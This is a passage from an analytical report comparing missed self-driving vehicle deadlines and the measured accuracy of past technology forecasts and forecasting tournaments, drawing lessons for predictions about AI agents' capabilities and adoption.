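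## Self-driving vehicles, where the forecast dates have passed

Self-driving vehicles are the closest earlier case of institutions setting dates for machines that act alone. The World Economic Forum (2025) says that predictions of their deployment "have tended to be overly optimistic". China's 2027 target for agents is still a year away, but governments have already missed two older targets for driverless vehicles. In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015, and in 2017 the British government said it wanted fully driverless cars on the road by 2021. The consultancy McKinsey published a projection for 2030 and has since asked the industry every two years when driverless vehicles will arrive.

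### A third of combat vehicles by 2015

The American goal was less demanding than it sounds. The law counted semi-autonomous and remotely controlled vehicles as unmanned, as well as autonomous ones. It also covered only vehicles that the Army would buy through one programme, Future Combat Systems, and not the thousands of tanks it already had.

Others soon described the goal more broadly. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, quoted the Senate's version of the bill, which referred to the ground combat vehicles of all the armed forces. In a 2002 study, the National Academies described the goal as one in three future Army systems of any kind, and doubted that the technology could develop fast enough for the Army's schedule.

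Congress gave DARPA $100 million towards the work, but the Army never got the fleet. In April 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, restructured the Future Combat Systems programme and cancelled its crewed vehicles (Feickert, 2011, *The Army's Ground Combat Vehicle and Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team Programs*). This removed most of the fleet that was supposed to be one-third robots. Read literally, the goal had become almost trivial, because buying a single combat robot through the remaining programme would have made the fleet 100% unmanned.

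Nobody claimed success on those grounds. As the deadline approached, the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, said the Army would fall well short. She called the goal "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*. Two years after the deadline, the Army's ground robots were still mostly small and unarmed. *Armed Robots* (Freedberg, 2017) reports that the Army spent $20.6 million to buy them that year, almost all for clearing mines and roadside bombs. Ten years after the deadline, the Army was still developing a robotic combat vehicle that it planned to have soldiers control from another vehicle. The Army hoped one operator would eventually be able to direct several of these vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV)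 Program* (2025).

The same law also called for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010. The Air Force missed that goal too, but unmanned aircraft spread quickly in other roles. Of the $521 million the Army spent on robotics in 2017, 79% went to aerial drones. Gubrud (2013), in *NYT warns of killer robot gap*, attributes the difference between air and ground vehicles to terrain, because a ground vehicle has to get over or around whatever is in its way, while a drone flies through mostly empty air.

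DARPA cited the goal as one reason for its Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished the first race in 2004, but five finished in 2005. Google hired some of the engineers when it began its self-driving project. The money and attention behind the military target therefore helped start a civilian industry, although the Army missed the target by a wide margin.

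### Driverless cars in Britain by 2021

In early 2016 Britain still required every test vehicle to carry a person who could take control. Fortune (2016) reported that the government valued the global autonomous driving market at £900 billion, and that nobody had settled who would be responsible after an accident.

Philip Hammond, then the finance minister, set the 2021 date in a television interview in November 2017. He said the objective was to have "fully driverless cars" in use by then, with no safety attendant on board, according to Road Safety GB's *Government confirms driverless cars to be tested on UK roads in 2018* (2017). He acknowledged that some would call this bold but argued that Britain had to embrace such technologies if it wanted to lead the next industrial revolution. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills noted that the Budget three days later also included a forecast that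 the industry would be worth £28 billion to the British economy. The date was partly meant to attract companies that were deciding where to invest.

People soon disagreed about what the government had promised. The Budget paper said the government "wants to see" driverless cars on the roads by 2021. Pinsent Masons' *Budget 2017* (2017) treated that date as the deadline for new rules allowing tests without a safety operator, and RAND's *Driverless Cars* (2017) also mentioned only tests. A government can keep a promise to allow testing by changing a regulation, but putting driverless cars into ordinary use also requires companies to build them and passengers to trust them.

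Britain had no driverless cars in ordinary use at the end of 2021. Parliament did not pass the main law, the Automated Vehicles Act, until 2024. It requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and makes a company answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives. In June 2025 ministers said they would bring forward the first commercial pilots without a safety driver to spring 2026, and planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027. A small pilot that started as soon as it was permitted would still have been more than four years late, and much less than Hammond described.

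Hammond was wrong about Britain but right that a car could carry passengers without a driver somewhere by 2021. In October 2020, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, a city with wide roads and little rain.

### McKinsey's receding dates

McKinsey's *Automotive revolution* (2016) projected that up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous, "once technological and regulatory issues have been resolved". "Up to" sets only a maximum, so a share of 1% would still fit the forecast. McKinsey could also attribute a low share to unresolved issues.

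The later surveys are more useful because they asked respondents for dates. They used the industry's levels of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. At Level 4, the car needs no human driver within a defined area or set of conditions.

| Survey | Driverless taxis at large scale | Fully autonomous trucks | Average slip since the previous survey |
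|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2026 or later | 2026 or later | none |
| 2023 | by 2030 | 2028 to 2031 | 2 to 3 years |
| 2025 | 2030 | 2032 | 1 to 2 years |

The 2021 row comes from McKinsey's *What's next for autonomous vehicles?*, which reports a survey of 75 executives working on autonomous driving at start-ups and established companies. Those from start-ups expected earlier dates. McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* gives the 2023 survey's date for taxis as 2030, but McKinsey's 2025 article *Where to next?* gives it as 2029.

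Over four years, the expected dates moved back by three to five years. In both 2021 and 2025, respondents expected large-scale driverless taxis to be five years away. The slippage may be slowing, since the dates moved back by more than a year per year between the first two surveys and by no more than that between the last two. The respondents may also have changed between surveys, and "2026 or later" is open-ended enough to include 2040.

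The executives surveyed in 2021 thought private cars capable of Level 4 highway driving would be possible by 2024 or 2025. That forecast was wrong. Carmakers have instead released the first Level 3 cars, and in 2025 the experts did not expect Level 4 city driving in private cars until 2032. The largest group, 49%, expected the mass market for private cars in 2035 to centre on an improved Level 2, with the driver still supervising. Only 39% expected Level 3 or higher, whereas 52% of the experts in 2023 had expected the market to move that way. If they are right, almost all driverless cars sold in 2030 will be taxis, which makes 15% of all sales very hard to reach.

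Some forecasters were more cautious. Just Auto reports a J.D. Power survey in which industry insiders did not expect driverless taxis to be ready for widespread public use until 2025, and thought fully autonomous cars were at least 12 years away for private buyers. The date for taxis looks reasonable for a handful of cities, and private buyers still cannot get a fully autonomous car.

### What has arrived

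Driverless taxis now give more than 700,000 rides a week by McKinsey's count, with over 450,000 in the United States and over 250,000 in China. If each taxi gives 20 rides a day, that takes about 5,000 vehicles. Europe has had more than 35 pilot projects for autonomous vehicles, and companies have demonstrated driverless trucks.

These taxis work as forecasters in the 2010s described, with an empty driver's seat and no one ready to take the wheel, but they run only in an initial set of cities in two countries. The experts in the 2025 survey expected driverless taxis to take another three to seven years to become widely available in all regions. A forecast for 2025 was correct if it predicted that driverless taxis would exist, but not if it predicted that they would be an ordinary way to travel.

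### Why general deployment was late

Drivers constantly meet situations that are each rare, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a mattress sliding off a van. Suppose one such situation arises once in a million miles. A test car driving 20,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 50 years. A million cars driving 10,000 miles each would together meet it 10,000 times a year. A car can therefore perform well in trials and still be unprepared for something that would happen every day across a country. McKinsey expected software to face more of these edge cases as cars moved into cities, bad weather and higher speeds. That is why companies began on roads they had already mapped, in places with good weather.

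A supervised car can fail safely, because the driver takes over. Once nobody is at the wheel, the car has to handle the failure itself, and its developer has to show that it does so well enough. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same death rate, the chance of no deaths in m miles would be:

P(no deaths) = e^(−1.2m / 100,000,000)

Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. A company with 100 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would therefore need 50 years without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were safer than human drivers. With 5,000 cars, it would need one year. The best evidence of safety comes from running a large fleet, but regulators want evidence before they allow one. Companies can learn sooner by counting minor crashes and using simulations,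 but neither measures deaths directly.

A self-driving vehicle also lacks the driver whom the law normally holds responsible. Somebody has to decide whether the carmaker, the software company or the owner pays for a crash, insurers have to price the risk, and an authority has to license the vehicle. In both 2021 and 2023, about 60% of those McKinsey surveyed called regulation the biggest bottleneck. The share who named technology rose from 26% to 32%, so some of the industry may have underestimated how hard the engineering would be.

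By 2025 the experts ranked high costs as the largest problem and uncertainty about liability and regulation as a medium one. McKinsey reads this as a sign that the industry is moving from development to deployment. In 2023, McKinsey had found that industry leaders expected a driverless taxi to need more than $5 billion of investment before its first commercial launch, about twice their estimate of two years earlier. An investment of $5 billion comes to $1 million per car if spread over 5,000 cars and $5,000 per car if spread over a million, but a company has to stay in business long enough to build that many.

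The sensors and computers in each car cost money too. Suppose they add $50,000 to the price and last five years, or $10,000 a year. A taxi that works 16 hours a day spreads this over 5,840 hours a year, at less than $2 an hour, and saves a driver's wage every hour. A private owner who drives an hour a day pays about $27 an hour to avoid driving. This is one reason the experts expect taxis to reach the market at Level 4 before private cars do.

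### Does the precedent apply to software agents?

People who doubt forecasts about AI agents often cite self-driving cars, perhaps partly because the delays are famous. One technology is not enough to establish a base rate, but it can suggest which parts of a forecast are likely to be late if agents face the same causes of delay.

Rare cases and liability are clearly obstacles for AI agents as well as for self-driving vehicles. An agent that handles invoices will meet rare cases, such as a supplier that changes its name and bank account in the same week. A firm that removes the employee who approves payments needs the agent to handle those cases too, and needs to know who pays when it gets one wrong. Drivers' supervision of Level 2 cars resembles the employee's approval of each payment, and the 2025 survey suggests that such supervision can last for decades even while the technology improves.

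Rare cases could be harder for agents than for cars, because failures in office work may be less obvious than a crash. Lee points out that goals may change during an office project, and that people may disagree about whether somebody did the work well. A firm might not discover for months that its agent had been applying the wrong discount, so it would learn from its failures more slowly than a taxi company does.

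The strongest objection to the comparison is that software costs almost nothing to copy. A taxi company that wants to double its fleet has to buy cars, rent depots and often get permission from another city. A firm doubling its agents only has to pay for more computing power, and an employee can start using one without a licence. Agents could therefore spread much faster than driverless cars have. But easy copying doesn't make an auditor more likely to let an agent release payments by itself, so it makes forecasts of how widely people will use agents more plausible but adds little support to forecasts of how much agents will decide.

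Many of an agent's errors are also reversible. A programmer can reject bad code before anyone runs it or restore yesterday's version afterwards, but nobody can undo a collision. Programming has already departed from the pattern of driving, since experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent often let it work without approving each action. Payments to fraudsters, leaked medical records and wrong dismissals are much harder to undo than bad code. The driving precedent should therefore apply more strongly to agents with authority over money or personal data than to agents that write drafts.

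Measured progress has also been slower in driving than in software. In the data that Hobbs and colleagues used for the OECD's extrapolation, the length of driving task that AI could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every 20 months, compared with every seven months for software tasks. At those rates, task length grows eightfold in five years for driving and about 380-fold for software. If failures came at a constant rate per hour, each doubling would halve that rate. Making a system 1,000 times as reliable would then take ten doublings, which is nearly 17 years at the pace of driving and less than six at the pace of software.

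That calculation probably makes software agents look more reliable than they are. With a constant failure rate, Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. OpenAI's workplace data show a similar weakness, with much faster gains at 50% success than at 80%. Self-driving cars could similarly complete most journeys years before anyone would let them drive with nobody inside, and fixing the remaining failures took most of the time and money.

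## What happened to older technology forecasts

Several researchers have collected old forecasts across many technologies, from dozens to thousands at a time, and checked how many came true. For forecasts made more than ten years ahead, the success rates they found range from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread probably comes from which forecasts the researchers chose and what they counted as success.

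### What counts as coming true

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) found that about 45% of them arrived in time. Eight judges rated each item from 1 to 5, according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), and an item counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. Ratings of 1 and 2 meant that the prediction had come true, and a 3 meant that it had not happened yet. Pervasive business use of computers was among the best-rated items, and human hibernation for months at a time was among the worst.

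This cut-off is stricter than it looks. If seven judges gave an item a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average would be 2.125 and the item would fail, although nearly everyone thought it had happened. If one of the seven found it remarkable and gave it a 1 instead, it would pass, so the result depends partly on how remarkable the judges found each item. The judges also differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had happened.

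Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected that percentage of them to come true, though he allows for other readings. If they gave each item a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item a 50% chance.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) puts their sample at 310 forecasts. In 2012, Carie Mullins, one of the four researchers, led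 a larger study for the US Defense Department that verified 1,055 forecasts from 300 documents.

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy then asked for a study of forecasts at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including Kahn and Wiener's book and reports by NASA and the United Nations. The forecasts covered technology and other subjects, such as population and the economy. Of the 435 that Mullins's team could verify, 152 (35%) succeeded.

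In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) assessed only whether a technology existed. They took 81 statements about military technology, nearly all for 2020, from five 1990s sources, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements. A technology passed if any technologically developed country had a fully tested prototype, a product for sale or a system in experimental use. The judges could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

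The Japanese government has checked by far the most forecasts, all from its own Delphi surveys. The research organisation RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s to improve on the expert panels of the time, according to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). A group of experts answers the same questionnaire at least twice, and after the first round each expert sees a summary of everyone's answers and may revise their own. Roughly every five years since 1971, Japan has used such a survey to ask experts when each of several hundred developments, or "topics", will happen, and has taken the middle answer as the forecast.

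The first five surveys contained 4,320 topics. Expert panels later found that about 70% had at least partly come true, as Yokoo reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011). The panels did not compare the predicted year with the actual one, because the actual year was often hard to establish.

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Test | Success rate |
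|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 | Judges' average rating of 2 or lower | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 in all | up to 10 | Within 30% of the predicted time | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 in all | 11 or more | Within 30% of the predicted time | 14% |
| Mullins, 2018 | 435 | 10 or more | Within 30% of the predicted time | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 | Exists in any developed country | 76% |
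| Yokoo, on Japan's surveys | 4,320 | up to 30 | At least partly true, whatever the date | about 70% |

The two highest success rates come from the two most lenient tests. The choice of forecasts also affects the rate, even when the test stays the same. Fye's group and Mullins's 2018 study used the same margin, but for forecasts looking more than ten years ahead, Fye's group found a success rate of 14% and Mullins found about 35%. The 2018 study's wider range of subjects doesn't explain the difference, since 37% of its technology forecasts succeeded. Its rate may be higher partly because Open Philanthropy chose the documents in part for their analytical rigour.

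### How far ahead people can see

Fye and colleagues tested nine characteristics of a forecast and found that only how far ahead it looked and the method behind it had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The 2012 study also found that shorter-term forecasts did better. Beyond ten years, the time horizon seems to make no difference in Mullins's 2018 figures, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20.

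However, the 30% margin gives distant forecasts more room for error. To estimate how often a random guess would succeed, Mullins assumed that an event was equally likely in any of 59 years. A ten-year forecast counts as correct if the event happens within three years of the predicted year, so a guess succeeds 7 times in 59, or 12% of the time. For a thirty-year forecast, the margin is nine years on either side, and a guess succeeds 19 times in 59, or 32% of the time. Ten-year forecasts therefore did nearly three times as well as guesses. For forecasts of more than 20 years, guesses succeed 23% to 38% of the time, and the forecasts did little or no better. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds this model of guessing unconvincing, and the 59 years are somewhat arbitrary. Still, a wider window makes a lucky guess more likely under almost any model.

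The same margin would be very tight for forecasts about agents. A prediction made in January 2025 for January 2028 would have to come true within 11 months of that date, so coming true too early would also count as a failure. By this rule, the *International AI Safety Report* was wrong to expect agents to complete hours-long software projects in 2027 or 2028, because they did so on METR's tasks in early 2026.

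### Trends, models and experts

A forecast's accuracy seems to depend heavily on the method used. The table shows Mullins's 2018 results for the five methods with more than ten forecasts, excluding 12 extreme errors.

| Method | Forecasts | Happened on time | Happened at any time | Average error when it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
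| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded almost three times as often as forecasts based on expert opinion, a gap too large to be chance. But all the expert forecasts came from one document, an early Delphi study that RAND published in 1964, and about half of the trend forecasts came from a single United Nations report on urban and rural population. The gap therefore partly reflects a difference in subject, since population is easier to forecast than invention because most of the people who will live in a city in 20 years are already alive.

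An earlier study by Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods best predicted when something would happen, but experts had the most predictions that came true at some point. That makes sense, because experts know which technical problems people are close to solving, while dates also depend on money, regulation and customers. In the 2018 results, however, only a third of the expert forecasts had come true at any time, half the share for quantitative trends. Those expert forecasts all came from one document, so the low share may reflect RAND's 1964 panel more than experts in general.

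Mullins also concluded that every method beat random guessing, which the results do not support. A random guess would succeed 21% of the time on average, while forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time. The statistical test was designed to detect whether a method was worse than guessing. It produced no evidence that the experts were worse, but that does not show they were better.

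Japanese transport forecasts showed no sign of becoming more accurate in the second round of Delphi surveys, although in theory that round should improve them. *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation* (Niyazov, Maibakh and Sukharev, 2026) checked forecasts on 167 topics. HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation* reports that 26.4% of first-round forecasts were accurate, compared with 23.4% of second-round ones, a drop that may be due to chance. Maibakh suggests that seeing the group's answers pushes people with unusual but correct views to conform. The second round of Japan's tenth survey did bring experts closer to agreement on many topics. According to Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, it narrowed the range of answers for about half of the topics and moved the middle estimate for about a fifth,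 usually to two or three years later.

A middle estimate can hide outlying views even if no expert conforms to the group. Experts in Japan's sixth survey forecast that livestock would be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. Shortly afterwards, in February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way. Yokoo says the difficulty of foreseeing when a breakthrough will come is a typical weakness of the method.

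Whether a government wrote the forecast seems to matter less. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often. Adding up Mullins's results by document gives similar success rates, 36% for governments and intergovernmental bodies and 32% for everyone else. Individual official documents varied far more. NASA's *Outlook for Space* was right 68% of the time, and the OECD's *Facing the Future*, from 1979, was right in 19 of 76 cases (25%). That OECD study used scenarios, like the one on AI in 2026, so its authors might object to having its statements scored as predictions.

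### Why computing has a better record

Forecasters have done best on computers and communications. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in that field came true, while fewer than about half did in every other field. Kott and Perconti found average scores of 0.87 for 38 statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems, and 0.65 for 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200. Computing also had one of the highest shares of fully realised topics in the Japanese surveys, while transport and energy did badly.

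Albright attributes this to steady trends. By 1967, the technologies behind computing and communications had been getting more capable and cheaper for some time, so Kahn and Wiener could extend a pattern that was already visible. Cheaper equipment also lets more people experiment with it, which helps keep the trend going. METR's time horizon is a similar trend for agents, although it goes back only to 2019 and measures ability but not cost.

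A trend can show what people will be able to do without showing which technology will let them do it. From the start, the Japanese surveys described services that the internet later provided, such as worldwide booking of hotels and transport. The fifth survey forecast that ISDN, a digital telephone network, would cover almost every country by 2004, but other technology overtook it. Yokoo notes that forecasts in computing and electronics failed for this reason more often than those in other fields.

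Kott and Perconti's high score for information technology covers only capability, not adoption. They left out adoption because it also depends on markets and, for weapons, on whether a war breaks out. One forecast they assessed was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Six of its eight judges gave it full marks, but the US Army fell far short of its 2015 goal for unmanned vehicles. Mullins makes the same distinction with flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be common did not.

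### The forecasts that nobody scored

Researchers can score only surviving forecasts that are specific enough to check. Kott and Perconti left out statements such as "growing role of information" because nobody could say whether they were true. Excluding them is reasonable, but it can make forecasters look more accurate than they were.

Suppose an analyst publishes 20 predictions about software. Ten are precise because they extend a trend the analyst has measured, and six of those come true. The other ten are hunches that are too vague to check, such as "agents will become central to finance". Two of these would turn out right if anyone could establish what the analyst meant.

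| How the researcher treats the ten vague predictions | Successes | Predictions scored | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores them by what the analyst meant | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| Drops them | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Accepts any development that roughly fits | 16 | 20 | 80% |

The analyst is equally good in all three rows. Dropping the vague predictions would lower the share that came true if the vague ones had come true more often than the precise ones. But people who lack good evidence have more reason to be vague, so the vague predictions may have come true less often.

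More forecasts go unchecked for lack of information than for vague wording. In 2018 Mullins's team considered 761 forecasts precise enough to check but verified only 435, because of limited time and missing data. The success rate among those was 35%. Across all 761, it would have been 20% if every unverified forecast had failed and 63% if every one had succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is far wider than most of the differences between methods. In the 2012 study, the team verified about half of the 2,092 forecasts it could have checked.

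Researchers also have to decide how to score hedged forecasts. Mullins treated "likely" and "should" as firm predictions and excluded "may" and "could", so he would have left out Deloitte's statement that as many as 75% of companies "may" invest in agentic AI. Kott and Perconti instead removed the caveats. They would score a statement that a weapon might be possible by 2020, given enough progress, as a prediction that it would be available by then. Cautious forecasts therefore received the same credit or blame as firm ones.

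Counting forecasts that only partly came true can also make a forecasting record look better. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2011) reports how many topics in each Japanese Delphi survey had come true about 20 years later. In the first survey, 28% had fully come true and 36% partly. In the fifth, 10% had fully come true and 58% partly. The combined totals are similar, at 64% and 68%, even though the share that fully came true fell by almost two-thirds.

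The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), a later Japanese review, covered 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys and again found a realisation rate of about 70%. A topic could count as partly realised if only some of its elements had happened. It could also count if its definition was unclear but it had come true to some extent, so vague wording could help a forecast pass. The final judges included people who had worked on earlier forecasting surveys, so some may have been sympathetic to the exercise.

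The judges in the military study may also have had a reason to be generous. All ten worked for the Army, and Kott was the chief scientist and Perconti the director of its research laboratory. Their laboratory manages research, and they concluded that long-range forecasts can help with that work. They also gave two higher figures, 81% for statements that were at least half true and 89% for those that pointed to a promising area of research, which a forecast can do without coming true.

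Strict scoring gives much lower numbers. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, scored well-known futurists individually and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Strict scoring can also be unfair. In 1964, RAND's experts expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's list of extreme errors includes a forecast from the same document that came true 42 years before the predicted date, apparently this one, but the experts probably had a more advanced weapon in mind.

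A high success rate may also mean that the predictions were easy. One forecast in Mullins's sample was that most of the world's population would still live in Asia in 2000. Open Philanthropy points out that researchers rarely have a baseline to compare the forecasts with, such as a poll of educated people from the same year or a simple extension of the existing trend. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a score of 80% took any skill. Most of the old forecasts also lacked probabilities, so researchers can't check their calibration the way forecasting tournaments do. Few of the forecasters had much reason to aim for accuracy, because nobody planned to check their predictions.

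The studies also provide little information about technologies that forecasters failed to predict. Kott and Perconti accept that failing to predict an important weapon is as serious as predicting one that never arrives, but they did not count such omissions. A panel could be right in all ten of its predictions about office software in 2025 without mentioning language models.

Measures of optimism can also leave out forecasts that never come true. Mullins reports that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but that result covers only the 236 events, out of 423, that eventually happened. The other 187 include events that are already late but may still happen. If they counted as late, the forecasts would look clearly too optimistic.

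### A starting point for forecasts about agents

The closest match for forecasts about agents two to five years ahead is Fye and colleagues' finding that about 38% of technology forecasts looking one to five years ahead came true on time. A forecast "by 2028" differs slightly because it can come true early but not late. In Mullins's 2018 sample, these differences roughly cancel out. About half of the 236 events that happened did so by the predicted date. That is just under 30% of all 423 forecasts, compared with 36% that came true within the margin allowed around the date. Someone who knows only that a forecast is specific and concerns new technology could therefore reasonably start by giving it a 30% to 40% chance of coming true on time.

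The 38% estimate should then be adjusted for the kind of forecast. In Mullins's sample, forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded about 1.4 times as often as the average forecast, while forecasts about the economy succeeded about half as often (17 out of 91). Applying these ratios to 38% gives roughly 50% for a capability forecast that extends a measured trend and 20% for a forecast of market size or spending. These figures are crude because the economic forecasts were mostly about things like national output, not software sales. Mullins also tried to predict accuracy from combinations of such characteristics and failed.

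There are good reasons to put the odds above 50% for capability forecasts. Computing has the best forecasting record of any field, and agents have so far developed faster than several institutions expected, which makes any forecast that something will be possible by a given date more likely to come true. But the 80% and 87% scores come from forecasts that had 20 to 33 years to come true. A forecast for 2028 has much less time, so it depends on the trend continuing at about the right speed.

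Computing's record gives much less support to adoption forecasts. One of Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts, "pervasive business use of computers," was about adoption, but they allowed 33 years for it. Gartner's expired predictions about software that acts for people had much shorter deadlines and did badly when they were specific enough to check. In transport, Niyazov's group found that forecasts were more accurate for technologies still in research or already spreading than for those just entering practical use, which is roughly where agents are in most firms. HSE University suggests that it is hard to tell at that stage which of several similar products will succeed commercially.

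One project has measured adoption dates directly. Kott and Perconti describe William Halal's TechCast, which asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Halal reported that errors in ten-year forecasts typically ranged from one year in one direction to three years in the other. However, he was evaluating his own project, which appears to rely on expert opinion to decide when a technology has reached 30%. Even if the figures are right, a three-year error matters much more over a short period. It would have made little difference to a forecast made in 1967 for 2000, but if someone predicted in 2025 that companies would adopt agents by 2028, and they do so in 2031, adoption will have taken twice as long as expected.

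## Forecasters whose accuracy is scored

Few people who made the older forecasts expected anyone to check them. In a forecasting tournament, organisers score every answer, so forecasters have a reason to be accurate and can learn how well they did. The best evidence that tournaments produce accurate forecasts comes from intelligence work, where questions usually resolve within about a year.

### The American intelligence tournaments

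IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting competition from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams recruited thousands of volunteers to answer about 500 questions, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a given date. Each team submitted one probability a day for every open question, and IARPA compared the teams' Brier scores with the score for a simple average of a control group's answers. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015). IARPA then dropped the other teams.

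The project randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions to test what made them more accurate. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports that less than an hour of training, in techniques such as starting from a base rate, improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Teams that shared information and criticised each other's reasoning were on average 23% more accurate than people working alone. Each year the project also put its best 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. Most of them stayed near the top the following year, which luck alone would not explain.

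Averaging helped as well, partly for a mathematical reason. Anna, who said 90% to five events of which three happened, scored 0.33, and Ben, who said 60%, scored 0.24. Their average forecast, 75%, scores 0.26, which is better than the 0.285 they managed between them. Because the Brier score squares errors, an average forecast can never score worse than its members do on average. The project then pushed its averages away from 50% with a formula like this one:

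p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. If several people reach 70% from different pieces of evidence, someone who knew all the evidence would be more confident than any of them. But if they have all read the same newspaper article, the adjustment makes the forecast overconfident.

The volunteers received a small gift voucher for taking part, whatever their accuracy, and the main reward for being right was a place on a leaderboard. But forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe, which gives them a reason not to exaggerate. Analysts who write press releases have no such reason. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. Saying 90% to sound decisive worsens the expected score to 0.25, the same as saying 50%.

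Everyone in the project was scored, so these experiments show what helps people who already receive scores but cannot isolate the effect of that feedback. The well-known claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by about 30% is also weaker than it sounds. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Leech and Yagudin point out that the comparison was between the project's best method of combining forecasts and the agencies' internal prediction market, where analysts traded on outcomes. The project's prediction market did about as well as the agencies' market, so much of the advantage may have come from the method of combining forecasts.

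### Canadian analysts and their hidden probabilities

An institution can forecast well without a tournament. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian government intelligence reports, to which analysts had attached numerical probabilities. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and senior analysts were better than junior ones.

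The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they had predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The problem was worst on harder questions and on those that mattered most for policy, perhaps because a confident mistake hurts an analyst's career more than a cautious success helps it. Mandel and Barnes showed that a simple mathematical adjustment removed much of the error. This is the strongest case for feedback in their study, because forecasters can correct a consistent bias only if they keep a record that reveals it.

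However, the study was not an experiment, and the analysts worked on questions that arose in their jobs, many of which were easy. It shows that officials can make accurate numerical forecasts, but not that using numbers improved their forecasts.

### Why a good one-year record may not carry over

Most of the American and Canadian questions covered periods of up to about a year. Governments and borders usually stay the same over a few months, so a forecaster can do well by knowing when to expect no change. Tetlock found in earlier research that political experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. Forecasters also learn slowly from long-range questions, because they have to wait years to find out whether they were right.

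Another difficulty is that small errors in forecasts of AI trends compound. Doubling times of seven months and 4.3 months lead to very different time horizons for 2030, but after one year the two forecasts differ only by a factor of about two. METR's measurements are noisy enough that they might not show by then which forecast was right.

### The 2022 tournament and AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By September 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the outcomes that occurred.

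| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
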